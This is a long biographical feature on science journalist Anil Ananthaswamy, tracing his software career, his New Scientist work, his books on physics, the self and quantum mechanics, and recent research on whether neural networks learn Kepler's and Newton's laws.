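# Anil Ananthaswamy: from software engineer to science journalist writing on AI

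## Engineering training, a software career and New Scientist

Anil Ananthaswamy is an India-born science journalist and author who has written for New Scientist, the London-based weekly science magazine, since 2000. Before becoming a journalist, he worked as a software engineer for more than ten years. His first three popular books are about telescopes, the neuroscience of the self and quantum mechanics. His fourth, *Why Machines Learn* (2024), explains the mathematics behind machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

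That first career shaped his interest in AI. In *Anil Ananthaswamy on the Mathematics of Neural Nets and AI* (2025), a podcast episode about his book, the physicist Sean Carroll asked him why he had chosen to write about the mathematics. Ananthaswamy replied that as a reporter on particle physics he had been content to understand the subject as well as he could, with no illusion that he could do it himself. But when machine learning researchers explained their algorithms to him, he thought, "hang on, this is something I could do". He attributed this to his background in engineering and software, and added that he did not mean he could do it the way they did. He was recalling this years later, but he did act on the thought during a fellowship at MIT in 2019-20, when he went back to programming and built neural networks of his own.

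### Engineering and distributed systems

Ananthaswamy earned a BTech at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras in 1985 and a master's degree in electrical engineering at the University of Washington in 1987, according to *Mr. Anil Ananthaswamy*, IIT Madras' citation for an award he later received. In *Off the Beaten Track*, an October 2013 interview in The Fifth Estate, IIT Madras' student magazine, he said that he went to the United States for graduate study because everyone was doing it. He also wished he had paid more attention to some of his teachers, including the professor who taught him classical mechanics, but said that what he did learn still informed his journalism.

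Ananthaswamy told The Fifth Estate that after his master's he went back to India and took a job in Bangalore, then moved within a year to a small software company. Indian software firms of that period did more "body-shopping" (hiring out their engineers to clients abroad) than development at home, and his employer sent him back to the United States. He decided that if he had to be there he might as well find work he liked, so he moved to Berkeley, California, to work on distributed network management systems. Short biographies, such as INK Talks' *Anil Ananthaswamy*, mention only Silicon Valley. Berkeley is outside Silicon Valley proper, but he has used the name loosely himself. The Interview Portal, a careers website, quotes him as saying that he worked in Bangalore and Silicon Valley for more than a decade.

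On his website, Ananthaswamy calls himself a former "distributed systems software engineer and architect". An architect decides how the parts of a large program fit together. A distributed system is a set of separate computers that work together on one job by exchanging messages over a network. Any machine can fail while the others keep running, and a message can arrive late, twice or never, so much of the engineer's work is deciding in advance what each machine should do in those cases. Network management software monitors the equipment on a network, collects reports of faults and traffic, and lets an operator change settings remotely.

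In these years Ananthaswamy also wrote a textbook, *Data communications using object-oriented design and C++*, which McGraw-Hill published in 1995 in its series on computer communications. C++ is a programming language, and object-oriented design builds a program from self-contained parts, each of which holds its own data and the operations on that data. The book shows how to build a working communications protocol, the set of rules by which two machines exchange data, and includes a complete version of ISO 7776, an international standard for the link between them. IIT Madras treats the textbook as his first venture into writing. It was his first published book, but he had been drawn to a very different kind of writing since childhood.

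### Rules by hand and rules from examples

A protocol of this sort is a good example of the software he knew. The sender numbers each block of data, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender retransmits any block that isn't acknowledged before a timer runs out. People devised and wrote down every one of those steps. In *How Did We Get Here?*, a short piece about his fourth book, Ananthaswamy recalls that "software engineers like me had to figure out the algorithms", the step-by-step procedures for turning an input into the required output. He told the science writer Ethan Siegel in 2024 that a machine learning program instead works out the algorithm from patterns in its training data, and that programmers would find it nearly impossible to write some of these algorithms themselves.

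A made-up case from network management shows the difference. Suppose an operator wants an alarm that goes off when a link develops a fault. An engineer might write a rule that sounds the alarm if more than three messages in a hundred go missing. Or the engineer could use an artificial neuron, a small unit of computation, and let it find a rule from past cases. The neuron gets two inputs for each link, the number of messages lost per hundred and the delay in tenths of a second. It multiplies each input by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results, and sounds the alarm if the total is above 3. Both weights start at 1.

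The first link in the records loses 4 messages and has a delay of 1, and technicians have marked it as faulty. The total is 5, so the alarm correctly goes off. The second link runs through a satellite. It loses 1 message and has a delay of 4, and technicians have marked it as healthy, but the total is again 5, so the alarm goes off when it should not. To correct this, each weight is lowered by a fifth of its input. The weight on lost messages falls from 1 to 0.8 and the weight on delay from 1 to 0.2. The faulty link now scores 3.4 and still sets off the alarm, while the satellite link scores 1.6 and does not. The weights now give delay little influence, although nobody wrote a rule to do that.

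Training is this process of adjusting weights, using example data, to reduce the errors. A neural network consists of many such units, connected so that the outputs of some become inputs to others, and a weight sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Ananthaswamy's example is a network that takes in a picture and should produce the word "cat". People label a large number of pictures, and training adjusts the connections until the network nearly always gives the right label. The network can then usually label pictures it has not processed before. This example shows the value of training better than the alarm does, because an engineer could have written the alarm's rule in an afternoon, but no one has managed to write one that identifies cats from the brightness of individual pixels.

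People still choose the inputs, the arrangement of the units, the examples and the method of correction. Two links are too few examples to learn from, and if every slow link in the records happened to be healthy, training could produce an alarm that ignores a slow link with a real fault. Ananthaswamy raised this danger with Siegel, using its usual name, overfitting. A program that overfits picks up a chance correlation in its training data and then, on new cases, makes mistakes that a person might not make.

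### From coding to reporting

In the 1990s, Ananthaswamy mostly wanted to write stories. He did not find software work fulfilling, according to a profile by Knight Science Journalism, the MIT programme that gave him his fellowship. After work he wrote short stories, and he dreamed of becoming a novelist. He told The Interview Portal that he had published a couple of stories in a children's magazine as a boy, and that the wish to write came back when he was well into his software career. He took fiction classes in Berkeley in the mid-to-late 1990s.

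Ananthaswamy came to science journalism through a chance meeting with an acquaintance who had been through the science communication programme at the University of California, Santa Cruz. "Something clicked", he told Knight Science Journalism. The course suited him because it combined science with writing. He had enjoyed popular science as a student, but it had never occurred to him that he could write it. Lincoln Barnett's *The Universe and Dr. Einstein* seems to have mattered more to him than the other books he read. According to INK Talks, he picked up a dog-eared copy one night as a cure for insomnia and finished it by early morning.

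He gave up what UC Santa Cruz Magazine's *Anil Ananthaswamy* (2016) calls a lucrative career to enrol in 1999, and he received his certificate in 2000. He told the magazine that the move was "taking a big chance", and told The Fifth Estate, "My heart wasn't in software". He thought living in the United States had made it easier because people there accept a change of direction at any age. He told The Interview Portal that writing is not lucrative and that a writer is "never too far away from being jobless".

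He credits his year in the Santa Cruz programme with teaching him the rigours of reporting. He told Knight Science Journalism that no story was off limits so long as he could understand the science and follow through with the reporting. An engineering degree helps with understanding the science, but he had to learn reporting from scratch in his thirties.

### Posts at New Scientist

In 2000 he went from Santa Cruz to London as an intern at New Scientist, the publication he most wanted to work for, and he worked for it in various roles over the next two decades. He told The Interview Portal that he was a freelancer, then a staff writer, then deputy news editor, but the dates of these moves are less certain. UC Santa Cruz's *Best Physics Book for 2010 authored by Anil Ananthaswamy '00* (2010) describes him in December 2010 as a reporter and editor there since the end of his course. By July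 2011 he had left the news desk and was a consultant to the magazine. His biography in NCBS News' *Reaching Out* (2011), the newsletter of a research institute in Bengaluru (formerly Bangalore), lists deputy news editor and physics news editor as his most recent posts. He was still a consultant when The Fifth Estate interviewed him in 2013. He has since written for New Scientist and other magazines as a freelancer and worked as an editor at PNAS Front Matter, the magazine section of a scientific journal.

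A deputy news editor spends more time on other people's stories than on writing new ones. *Deputy News Editor*, a job advertisement from the British Sunday newspaper The Observer, describes a role commissioning and editing news coverage, coming up with ideas and working closely with reporters. New Scientist's *US Assistant News Editor* describes a similar but more junior job, which includes editing and publishing three or more online stories a day. Neither advertisement is for Ananthaswamy's own job, and the pace online was probably gentler in the 2000s, but they give a fair idea of the work, which is largely judging quickly whether a new result is worth reporting and whether the reporter has got it right. In 2011, Ananthaswamy complained mildly to NCBS News that a science journalist has perhaps three hours or half a day to understand research that took someone years.

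When he taught journalism, Ananthaswamy used climate change denial and the dispute between evolution and creationism as examples of stories in which giving each side equal space misleads the reader. He told The Fifth Estate that such stories need reporters with "enough expertise to separate the wheat from the chaff". That standard is demanding, but it is easier to meet in a field where the reporter has some training.

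### The physics prize

His best-known feature from this period is "Hip, hip array", on the plans for the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope made of many separate receivers. Astronomers combine the receivers' signals so that they work as one enormous instrument, and the name refers to the total area that collects radio waves. In *From Mars to the multiverse*, Matin Durrani described the project at the time as more than 3,000 dishes for sites in southern Africa and Australia. The article won Ananthaswamy the first Physics Journalism Prize, sponsored by the Institute of Physics in London and the Science and Technology Facilities Council, a British funding body.

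Ananthaswamy probably won the 2012 competition and collected the prize early in 2013, though sources disagree on the date. Some biographical accounts imply 2010, which cannot be right because the prize did not yet exist. Science and Technology Facilities Council's *New prize for journalism aims to change perceptions of physics* places its launch in the year of the Higgs boson discovery and the Curiosity rover's landing on Mars, which was 2012. IIT Madras dates his win to 2012, and The Fifth Estate to February 2013. The organisers' own announcement, Science and Technology Facilities Council's *Nominations now open for the STFC and IOP Physics Journalism Prize 2013* (2013), says he won "last year". Durrani, of the magazine Physics World, watched the Institute's president present the prize at a reception in London, after a lecture by the astronomer Martin Rees. The 2010 date may come from confusion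 with another honour, since Physics World chose his first book as its book of the year for 2010.

The winner received a trip to research facilities in Japan. Ananthaswamy told Outlook India, in its article *Anil Ananthaswamy*, that he appreciated the honour and loved writing about experiments in remote, extreme places. The Institute also publishes Physics World, so both honours came from the same organisation. The sponsors wanted journalists to "help spread excitement about the subject", so the prize is good evidence that physicists liked the way he explained physics, but it was not intended to reward scrutiny of physicists.

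### The Bengaluru workshop and the alumnus award

In 2011 he began teaching journalism, at the first science journalism workshop held by the National Centre for Biological Sciences (NCBS) in Bengaluru. The workshop ran from 24 August to 4 September and had ten places, nearly all for NCBS students and staff. Ananthaswamy taught feature writing, Peter Aldhous, who ran New Scientist's San Francisco bureau, taught news writing, and Geoff Hyde of NCBS taught the class how to analyse a scientific paper. No doctorate was required. Ananthaswamy told NCBS News that he had none himself, and that a specialist can approach a topic with fixed ideas.

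The organisers also wanted Bengaluru's scientists to discuss why science journalism matters, a subject Ananthaswamy felt strongly about. He told The Fifth Estate that Western scientists almost always answered his emails and that many would spend an hour or two explaining their work, whereas scientists in India sometimes did not send even a polite refusal. He also blamed lazy journalism for the distrust between scientists and journalists.

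Shreya Dasgupta attended the two-week workshop in 2013 planning to do a PhD and left wanting to be a writer. She described it in *Building a community of science journalists in India*, published in NCBS News. The class read papers, wrote news stories and saw how editing changed them. They reported on a mock conference, and they followed and interviewed researchers who were sawing through a termite mound on the campus, then each wrote a feature. The former students she names include Aathira Perinchery, from the first class, who later won an AAAS Kavli science journalism award, and Sandhya Sekar, programme manager of the environmental news site Mongabay India. Her examples are success stories published in the host institute's own newsletter, and she does not say how many participants went on to other things. She also acknowledges that no workshop of this length can fully prepare anyone for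 a career in science writing in India.

The pandemic stopped the course in 2020 and 2021. The tenth edition took place in February 2023, according to NCBS's *10th Annual Science Journalism Workshop*, which suggests that there was none in 2022 either. Before arriving, participants that year had to rank a set of short write-ups of research papers from best to worst. Mahima Samraik's *Reflections from the forge* describes the eleventh edition, which Ananthaswamy led in March 2024.

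IIT Madras gave him its Distinguished Alumnus Award in 2014 for his science writing. In the citation, the institute praised his success on the "less-trodden path of Science Journalism" and mentioned his years in software only in the sentence about the textbook. In 2026 he joined its department of data science and AI, a field closer to his original training, as a professor of practice.

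## Three books on telescopes, the self and the double-slit experiment

Ananthaswamy published three popular science books between 2010 and 2018. In each, he explores a question too large for a magazine feature through something he can describe closely, such as an instrument, a patient or an experiment.

### The Edge of Physics

He first meant to write a novel and got a book deal for it, but told Knight Science Journalism that he "never wrote a single word" of it after signing the contract. Instead he talked to his editor about a non-fiction book comparing telescopes and monasteries, both of which people build on remote mountaintops to ponder their place in the universe. In Frontline's *Cosmic quest* (2010), he said the idea came together once he was physics news editor at New Scientist, and that the travel, research and writing took a little over four years. By then the book was mostly about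 telescopes. Penguin sold it in India as *The Edge of Reason*, his working title, because it thought bookshops there would not know where to shelve a book with "physics" on the cover.

In the prologue, which the bookseller Biblio reprints, Ananthaswamy describes meeting Saul Perlmutter in December 2004. Perlmutter had led one of the two teams that found that the universe's expansion was speeding up. Cosmologists attribute this to an unknown "dark energy". Together with dark matter, which they know only by its gravity, it left about 96 per cent of the universe unexplained. Theorists had many ideas but few data to choose between them. Ananthaswamy also describes a 2007 meeting in San Francisco where Leonard Susskind defended string theory, which seems to allow for 10<sup>500</sup> universes or more. Lawrence Krauss objected that physicists would accept untestable universes only if the same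 theory also made many predictions they could test. The speakers agreed that only experiments could break the impasse, so Ananthaswamy went to see the experiments.

Two of the ten chapters are about neutrinos, particles with no electric charge and almost no mass. A neutrino can cross a galaxy or a planet without hitting anything, so it can carry information from places that light cannot escape, but it is also hard to detect. Occasionally one hits an atom in water or ice, and the collision produces a charged particle that moves faster than light travels in that material. The particle gives off a faint blue glow called Cherenkov light. Physicists work out the neutrino's direction from when the light reaches different sensors, and its energy from the amount of light.

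The detector has to be huge because collisions are so rare, and its material has to be clear and dark. It also has to be deep, because cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce a constant shower of other particles that glow in the same way. A kilometre or more of water or ice stops most of these particles. Particles coming up from below are even more useful, since only a neutrino can have crossed the Earth to produce them.

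Lake Baikal in Siberia offers all of this without any digging. The telescope Ananthaswamy visited had 228 sensors about 0.7 miles (1.1 kilometres) down, according to *Ice fishing for neutrinos* (2010), an excerpt from the book in Discover magazine. The physicists could not afford ships and submersibles, so they waited for the lake to freeze and put their winches on the ice. Each year between February and April, they hauled the telescope up, repaired it and lowered it again before the ice broke up. Ananthaswamy told The Antarctic Sun (2010), a news publication of the US Antarctic programme, that this was his most difficult journey. He arrived in "European summer shoes" and found that the only way to the site was a drive of about 40 kilometres across the frozen lake.

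Ananthaswamy went to the South Pole in the southern summer of 2007-08, when engineers were still building the IceCube observatory, which uses the ice as its detector. Halzen and Kelley (2024), of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explain that air bubbles scatter light in the upper ice and disappear only below 1,350 metres, so the sensors start at 1,450. The drillers melted each hole with a jet of water at 88 °C, then had about 30 hours to lower a cable carrying 60 sensors before the hole became too narrow. Nobody can bring the sensors back up for repair. The finished array has 5,160 sensors in a cubic kilometre of ice, on cables mostly 125 metres apart, according to IceCube's *Detector*. A particle moving at almost the speed of light covers that distance in about 417 nanoseconds, and the sensors' clocks are accurate to about 2 nanoseconds. The order in which the sensors detect light therefore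 gives a good estimate of the particle's path.

The crew lowered the last cable in December 2010, months after the book came out. Construction had cost $279 million. In *What it takes to do extreme astrophysics*, a talk he gave that month, Ananthaswamy said the Baikal team had spent 20 million over 20 years, but he didn't name the currency.

IceCube has since found high-energy neutrinos from deep space, the first individual sources of them, and a glow of neutrinos from our own galaxy. Baikal has a much larger successor, which had 4,212 sensors by April 2025, according to *Measurement of the diffuse astrophysical neutrino flux over six seasons* (2025). This successor has independently detected the neutrinos from deep space at 5.1 sigma, just above the level at which physicists usually claim a discovery.

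In *Einstein Meets Quantum Physics at the South Pole*, his summary of the chapter on the book's website, Ananthaswamy asked whether IceCube could point physicists towards the correct theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity. Neutrinos come in three types and change from one to another as they travel. Many theories of quantum gravity predict that space and time fluctuate at extremely small scales, and these fluctuations would gradually damp the changes between types. In *Planck-Scale Constraints on Quantum Gravity-Induced Neutrino Decoherence with IceCube*, Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) looked for the damping in 368,071 neutrinos produced in the atmosphere and found none. Their limits exclude the effect at its natural expected strength, whether it stays constant with energy or grows as fast as the cube of the energy. IceCube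 can therefore test ideas about quantum gravity, as he hoped, but so far it has ruled some out without pointing to the right one.

Reviewers liked the travelling more than the theory. Physics World made it book of the year, and Margaret Harris (2010) explained why in *Top 10 books for 2010*. Cosmology writers have little to add, in her view, after saying that 96 per cent of the universe is a mystery, and Ananthaswamy's "ingenious solution" was to write about the practical side. Casey O'Hara (2010) had worked on IceCube for a month, so could judge the book's description of life there, and called it "spot-on" in Physics Today. Mail & Guardian's *Learning the truth about our place in the universe* (2010) complained mildly of too many cameo roles and some lengthy technical passages.

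Reviewers' main criticism was of the ending, where Ananthaswamy leaves the experiments for string theory and other universes. O'Hara thought that the last chapter began to overreach. *Physics at the end of the Earth*, an otherwise enthusiastic review in Physics World, objected that the experiments in the book would never detect strings and that other universes are probably undetectable even in principle. The complaint is fair, since Ananthaswamy set out to see whether experiments could rein in speculation, although his prologue includes Krauss's version of the same objection.

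### The Man Who Wasn't There

The second book grew partly out of "Do No Harm", a feature Ananthaswamy wrote for the online magazine Matter about body integrity identity disorder (BIID). The psychiatrist Femi Oyebode describes BIID as a rare disorder in which people want to acquire a physical disability and feel incomplete while able-bodied. Some try to amputate a limb themselves, and others go to an underground surgeon. According to a summary of the feature by the bioethics news site BioEdge, a man named Furth had found a surgeon in Asia who would remove a healthy limb for $6,000. After Furth died in 2005, a former client, "Patrick", took over as broker. The surgeon, "Dr Lee", lied to nurses, falsified paperwork and coached patients to give false medical histories, but was convinced he was acting ethically.

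According to BioEdge, the surgeon's patients had all been delighted. That does not settle whether the operations are right, because a secret practice gets no independent follow-up and a patient with regrets has good reason to keep quiet. The feature won Ananthaswamy a British science writers' award for best investigative journalism, which BookBrowse lists among his honours.

Ananthaswamy uses BIID in the book as evidence about what a self is. He explained his approach to Simon Worrall in *How Neuroscience Is Helping Answer the Question 'Who Am I?'* (2015). While everything in the brain works, he said, "we don't get a handle on what is happening", so he looked at conditions in which some part of the sense of self goes wrong. Each chapter covers one condition or a related group, including schizophrenia, autism and out-of-body experiences.

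He explains BIID by comparing it with phantom limbs. The brain keeps maps of the body, and on this account a person perceives those maps. After an amputation, the map may fail to update, so the person still feels the missing limb. In BIID, the limb is healthy but the brain has not mapped it properly, so it does not feel like the person's own. If that is right, the brain has to produce the feeling of owning one's body, and a healthy limb does not guarantee it.

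Alzheimer's disease affects what Ananthaswamy calls the narrative self, the story that people tell themselves and others about who they are. The disease first stops new memories from joining the story and then erodes the old ones. Ananthaswamy's example is a man called Allen, whose disease has "scrambled his narrative", as Publishers Weekly put it in its review of *The Man Who Wasn't There*.

The title comes from a case of Cotard's syndrome, in which people believe that they are dead or do not exist. Doctors have recorded only a few hundred cases. Graham, a 48-year-old man, was convinced that his brain had died, and no evidence could change his mind, according to India Currents' *What Is I*. Yet he could walk, talk and take the bus. Descartes argued that he could not doubt his own existence while he was thinking, but Graham was evidently thinking and still denied his. Ananthaswamy takes Cotard's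 to show that the feeling of existing depends on brain processes that can fail.

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Gregory raised a serious objection to inferring the structure of something from the ways it breaks. Removing a resistor may make a radio howl, but it doesn't follow that the resistor was there to prevent howling. A disordered brain is also a different system from a healthy one, and it may have had years to adapt. What Graham told people fits two accounts. He may have lost a feeling of existence that other people have, or depression may have made everything feel flat and unreal to him, and a separate fault in his reasoning may have let him accept an absurd explanation.

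The argument does not depend on one case. Alzheimer's can destroy a person's life story without making them doubt that their legs are their own, while someone with BIID can disown a leg and still remember their life perfectly well. If each ability can fail while the other survives, the two cannot be a single process, whatever each of them does in a healthy brain. Brain damage also cannot explain every disturbance in the sense of ownership, because experimenters can produce one for a few minutes in healthy people. They stroke a visible rubber hand and the volunteer's own hidden hand at the same time, and many volunteers begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs.

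This is a good defence of the claim that the self has separable parts, though it helps least with Cotard's, the most striking case. It also doesn't show that the self is only those parts. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in a comment the publisher uses to promote the book, said that in Ananthaswamy's analysis "the self appears an illusion". Ananthaswamy was more cautious with Worrall, saying that much of what people take to be the self is a set of processes that can separate from one another, but that philosophers and neuroscientists have not settled whether something lies beneath them.

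The book made the long list for the 2016 PEN/E. O. Wilson Literary Science Writing Award. Ananthaswamy quotes two journals on his website's page for *The Man Who Wasn't There*. Science compared his portraits of patients to those of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, and Nature praised him for bridging the gap between patients' memoirs and the scientific literature. Such pages leave out complaints, but it matters that two scientific journals thought he had the science right. India Currents noticed a parallel with the Upanishads, ancient Indian texts that also approach the self by elimination, setting aside the body, mind and memories in turn because all of them change.

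### Through Two Doors at Once

Ananthaswamy's third book, which came out in August 2018, is about the double-slit experiment. Complete Review quotes his description of it as the story of quantum mechanics "from the perspective of one classical experiment" and its variations. Thomas Young described the first version of the experiment to the Royal Society in November 1803. Tushna Commissariat's review, *Two paths diverged* (2018), opens with Young's promise that anyone could repeat it "with great ease, wherever the sun shines".

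In the modern version, a source sends particles of light (photons) one at a time towards a barrier with two narrow slits. Each photon that gets through makes a single dot on a screen behind the barrier. As the dots build up, they form bright and dark stripes, called fringes, the pattern two overlapping waves would produce.

In quantum mechanics, each route to a point on the screen has an amplitude, a quantity that can reinforce or cancel another. To find the intensity, the rate at which photons arrive, a physicist adds the amplitudes, then squares the total. If each slit contributes an amplitude of size *a*, the intensity with one slit open is *a*². With both open, it depends on how much the two routes differ in length. If they are equal or differ by a whole number of wavelengths, the amplitudes reinforce each other and the intensity is (*a* + *a*)² = 4*a*². If the routes differ by half a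 wavelength, the amplitudes cancel and the intensity is (*a* − *a*)² = 0. Between these extremes, the intensity is 2*a*²(1 + cos φ), where the angle φ measures how far out of step the amplitudes are.

Suppose that with one slit open, 100 photons a minute reach each of two small detectors, one where a bright fringe appears when both slits are open and the other where a dark fringe appears. Opening the second slit raises the count at the bright fringe to 400, although 200 might seem the most that two slits could supply. It also stops photons from reaching the dark fringe, where the count drops to 0. This happens even when only one photon is in the apparatus at a time.

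If something records which slit each photon went through, the fringes vanish, even if nobody reads the record. The two routes now leave different traces, so each amplitude is squared before the two are added, which gives *a*² + *a*² = 2*a*² everywhere. Both detectors count 200. The total number of photons is unchanged, because 4*a*² and 0 average out to 2*a*².

Physicists agree about these counts but disagree about what happens between the source and the screen. In *Interactions*, an interview about the book, Ananthaswamy said the experiment can be used to explain the main alternatives to the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional view associated with Niels Bohr. On that view, it makes no sense to ask which slit a photon went through if its path was not recorded. The amplitudes give the odds of each result, and a measurement produces one of them. The weak point of the Copenhagen interpretation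 is that it does not say exactly what counts as a measurement.

Bohmian mechanics keeps both a particle and a wave. An electron, for example, takes a definite path through one slit, while its wave goes through both and steers it away from the dark fringes. The many-worlds interpretation has no such steering and gives measurement no special role. Both routes are real, and the world branches when a detector records the path, with "left" recorded in one branch and "right" in the other. Without a record, the two routes can still interfere, so Penguin Random House is imprecise when it advertises the book by asking whether the universe splits each time a particle goes through the double slit.

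Physicists can test spontaneous collapse theories against the other interpretations. In these theories, a particle's wave occasionally shrinks to one place at random, without any measurement. This is so rare for a single particle that the fringes survive, but a large object contains so many particles that one of them will trigger a collapse almost at once. If these theories are right, fringes should fade as experimenters send heavier objects through the slits, even with nothing recording the path. The other three interpretations all predict the same counts, so the experiment can illustrate how they differ but can't show which is right.

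The simple version also cannot show entanglement, the link between separated particles that troubled Einstein most, because it involves one particle at a time. A book about quantum mechanics as a whole therefore needs the more elaborate variations, and The Wire's *The DIY Experiment That Captures 'All the Mystery of Quantum Physics'* remarked that this supposed biography of an experiment goes into "much weirder terrain".

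Reviewers again praised the book. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review, and Smithsonian and Forbes both put it on their lists for 2018. Philip Ball, a science writer with his own book on quantum mechanics, said in Nature that Ananthaswamy offers "some of the most lucid explanations I've seen of other interpretations".

### A shared way of working

All three books divide a large question into pieces that a reader can picture. Each chapter of *The Edge of Physics* covers one project in one place. *The Man Who Wasn't There* is organized around disorders and the people who live with them, and *Through Two Doors at Once* around new versions of the same apparatus. Ananthaswamy then lets the people closest to each piece explain it. A 2010 review of *The Edge of Physics* in CERN Courier noted that he describes the ATLAS detector at CERN through conversations with the physicists and engineers who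 built it. Physics World's reviewer was pleased that he also spent time with technicians and postgraduate students. In *The Man Who Wasn't There*, the patients do the explaining, since only they can report what it is like to disown a leg.

He told The Antarctic Sun that *The Edge of Physics* has no formulae and that he never stays on a hard concept for more than three or four paragraphs before turning to something else. One such break is about a Russian attempt, in the winter of 1904-05, to move soldiers and munitions across Siberia by laying railway track over a frozen lake.

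He kept travelling even where the subject did not require it. He ends *The Man Who Wasn't There* in Varanasi, in northern India, and admitted to Worrall that the trip did not help him answer the question of what the self is. It did let him write about a place where the Buddha had tried to answer it. The interpretations of quantum mechanics are about as abstract as the string theory that reviewers disliked at the end of his first book, and he could not travel anywhere to see them. He handled them better than the string theory, probably because he could keep returning to the two slits and ask what happens there under each interpretation.

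## The MIT fellowship and the route to Why Machines Learn

Machine learning drew Ananthaswamy back to programming because, unlike particle physics or neuroscience, it was something he could try himself. A neutrino telescope needs a cubic kilometre of ice and a drilling crew, but anyone who can program can train a small neural network on an ordinary computer.

Ananthaswamy writes in *How Did We Get Here?* that around 2015 he found himself writing more articles about machine learning in fields such as astronomy and medicine, but on Carroll's Mindscape Podcast he dated this to 2016 or 2017. By either account, he had been covering the subject for at least two years before he had time to study it properly, as a Knight Science Journalism fellow at MIT in 2019-20.

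According to the Knight Science Journalism profile, he divided the year between machine learning and materialism, the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical. He attended a seminar series on free will with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He also thought of exploring materialism in fiction, so he evidently still wanted to write a novel after abandoning an earlier one.

To learn machine learning, he took a class in Python, the language most researchers in the field use, alongside MIT's teenage undergraduates. By his own account, he had not programmed for almost 20 years. He also learned PyTorch, a code library for building and training neural networks.

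### Kepler's problem

Each fellow had to do a project, and his was to test whether a neural network could do what Johannes Kepler did. In the early 1600s, Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars to show that the planet moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus (one of the two points that define an ellipse's shape). He also found that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He later found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its ellipse's longest diameter.

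The answer came quickly and was "absolutely not". Ananthaswamy told the Mindscape Podcast that Kepler had only a few tens of positions for Mars and Jupiter, far too few to train a network. Kepler had more data than that, since he inherited decades of Brahe's records, which *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes as vast. But he worked out the orbit of Mars from a small selection of them, and even the full archive was small by machine learning standards.

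Ananthaswamy wrote a simple simulation of the solar system to generate the data he needed. In his July 2024 article for Nautilus magazine, *The Elegant Math of Machine Learning*, he says he produced ten years of daily positions, about 3,650 for each planet. That is long enough for Mars to orbit the Sun five times.

He trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) on these positions. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network, which takes in a sequence one item at a time and combines each item with numbers carried over from the previous step. In a simple recurrent network, the influence of early items tends to fade as each step overwrites those numbers. An LSTM has a separate memory. At each step, it computes multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the result to pass on. Training adjusts the weights that produce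 these multipliers.

After many false starts, the network could predict where Mars would be in, say, five years. Ananthaswamy was "instantly hooked", although he could see that it fell far short of Kepler. It used positions to predict other positions without producing an equation, and he did not yet have the skills to work out how it made its predictions.

When Carroll asked whether a network could ever get to Kepler's laws from Kepler's data, Ananthaswamy said that today's networks need far too many examples, and that Kepler also brought a great deal of prior knowledge to the problem. Ananthaswamy included calculus in that knowledge, but Newton and Leibniz developed it only after Kepler's death. As for the missing equation, he suggested that the network's weights embody something very similar to what Kepler worked out, but that it is hard to extract.

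### Predicting an orbit and finding its law

Researchers have since tested that suggestion on much larger networks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position from earlier positions of each star and its planets, recorded at regular intervals. On systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

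Vafa and colleagues then checked whether their network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which explains Kepler's ellipses. Under this law, the force between a star and a planet is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that already represents the law in some form should need only a few examples of forces to predict the rest correctly. They gave theirs 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the others badly.

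They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)).

For comparison, they gave another model the true masses, velocities and relative positions, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. The comparison was slightly unfair because the transformer had to infer the masses from the motion. Still, three of the transformer's five formulas left out distance, which it could have calculated directly from its input.

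This is good evidence that a network can predict a motion almost perfectly without having learned Newton's law. But Ananthaswamy had suggested only that his network contained something like Kepler's laws, and a follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), gives that idea some support. It traces part of the failure to learn Newton's law to the rounding. A transformer starts out treating the 7,000 values as unrelated symbols, so it has to learn from data that value 3,000 lies next to value 3,001. Vafa and colleagues' network had learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not have computed accurate distances.

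Liu and colleagues therefore trained smaller transformers on unrounded coordinates. They added random noise to the inputs, which taught the networks to cope with their own small errors. Then they varied the number of past positions each network could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the results reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

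Two positions are enough for Newton's method. If there were no force, a planet would simply repeat its last step, and gravity adds a small correction:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration depends only on the planet's current position, so older positions don't help calculate it. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. This also gave better long-range forecasts, because the ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone can therefore favour the method that does not involve the force.

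Liu's blog post about this work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, says that transformers learn Kepler's laws. That goes a little too far, since he and his colleagues found the ellipses in their own modified networks, not in the original one. Their method also works only if the researcher already knows what to look for. They acknowledge that the network that computes forces still does not produce Newton's equation, which is the same gap that Ananthaswamy ran into.

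*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the rounded coordinates and added some physics to the training. In one version, the network also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit (Kepler's equal-areas law in modern form). Its average squared error in forecasting positions fell from 1.08 to 0.14, in units of the squared Earth–Sun distance, although the error without the angular momentum task varied enormously between training runs.

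Forces remained difficult to predict. Christou and colleagues scored each predicted force direction from 1 (exactly right) to 0 (at a right angle to the true direction). Their best network averaged 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain one. The force always points at the star, whatever the masses, so missing information about mass cannot explain the low scores.

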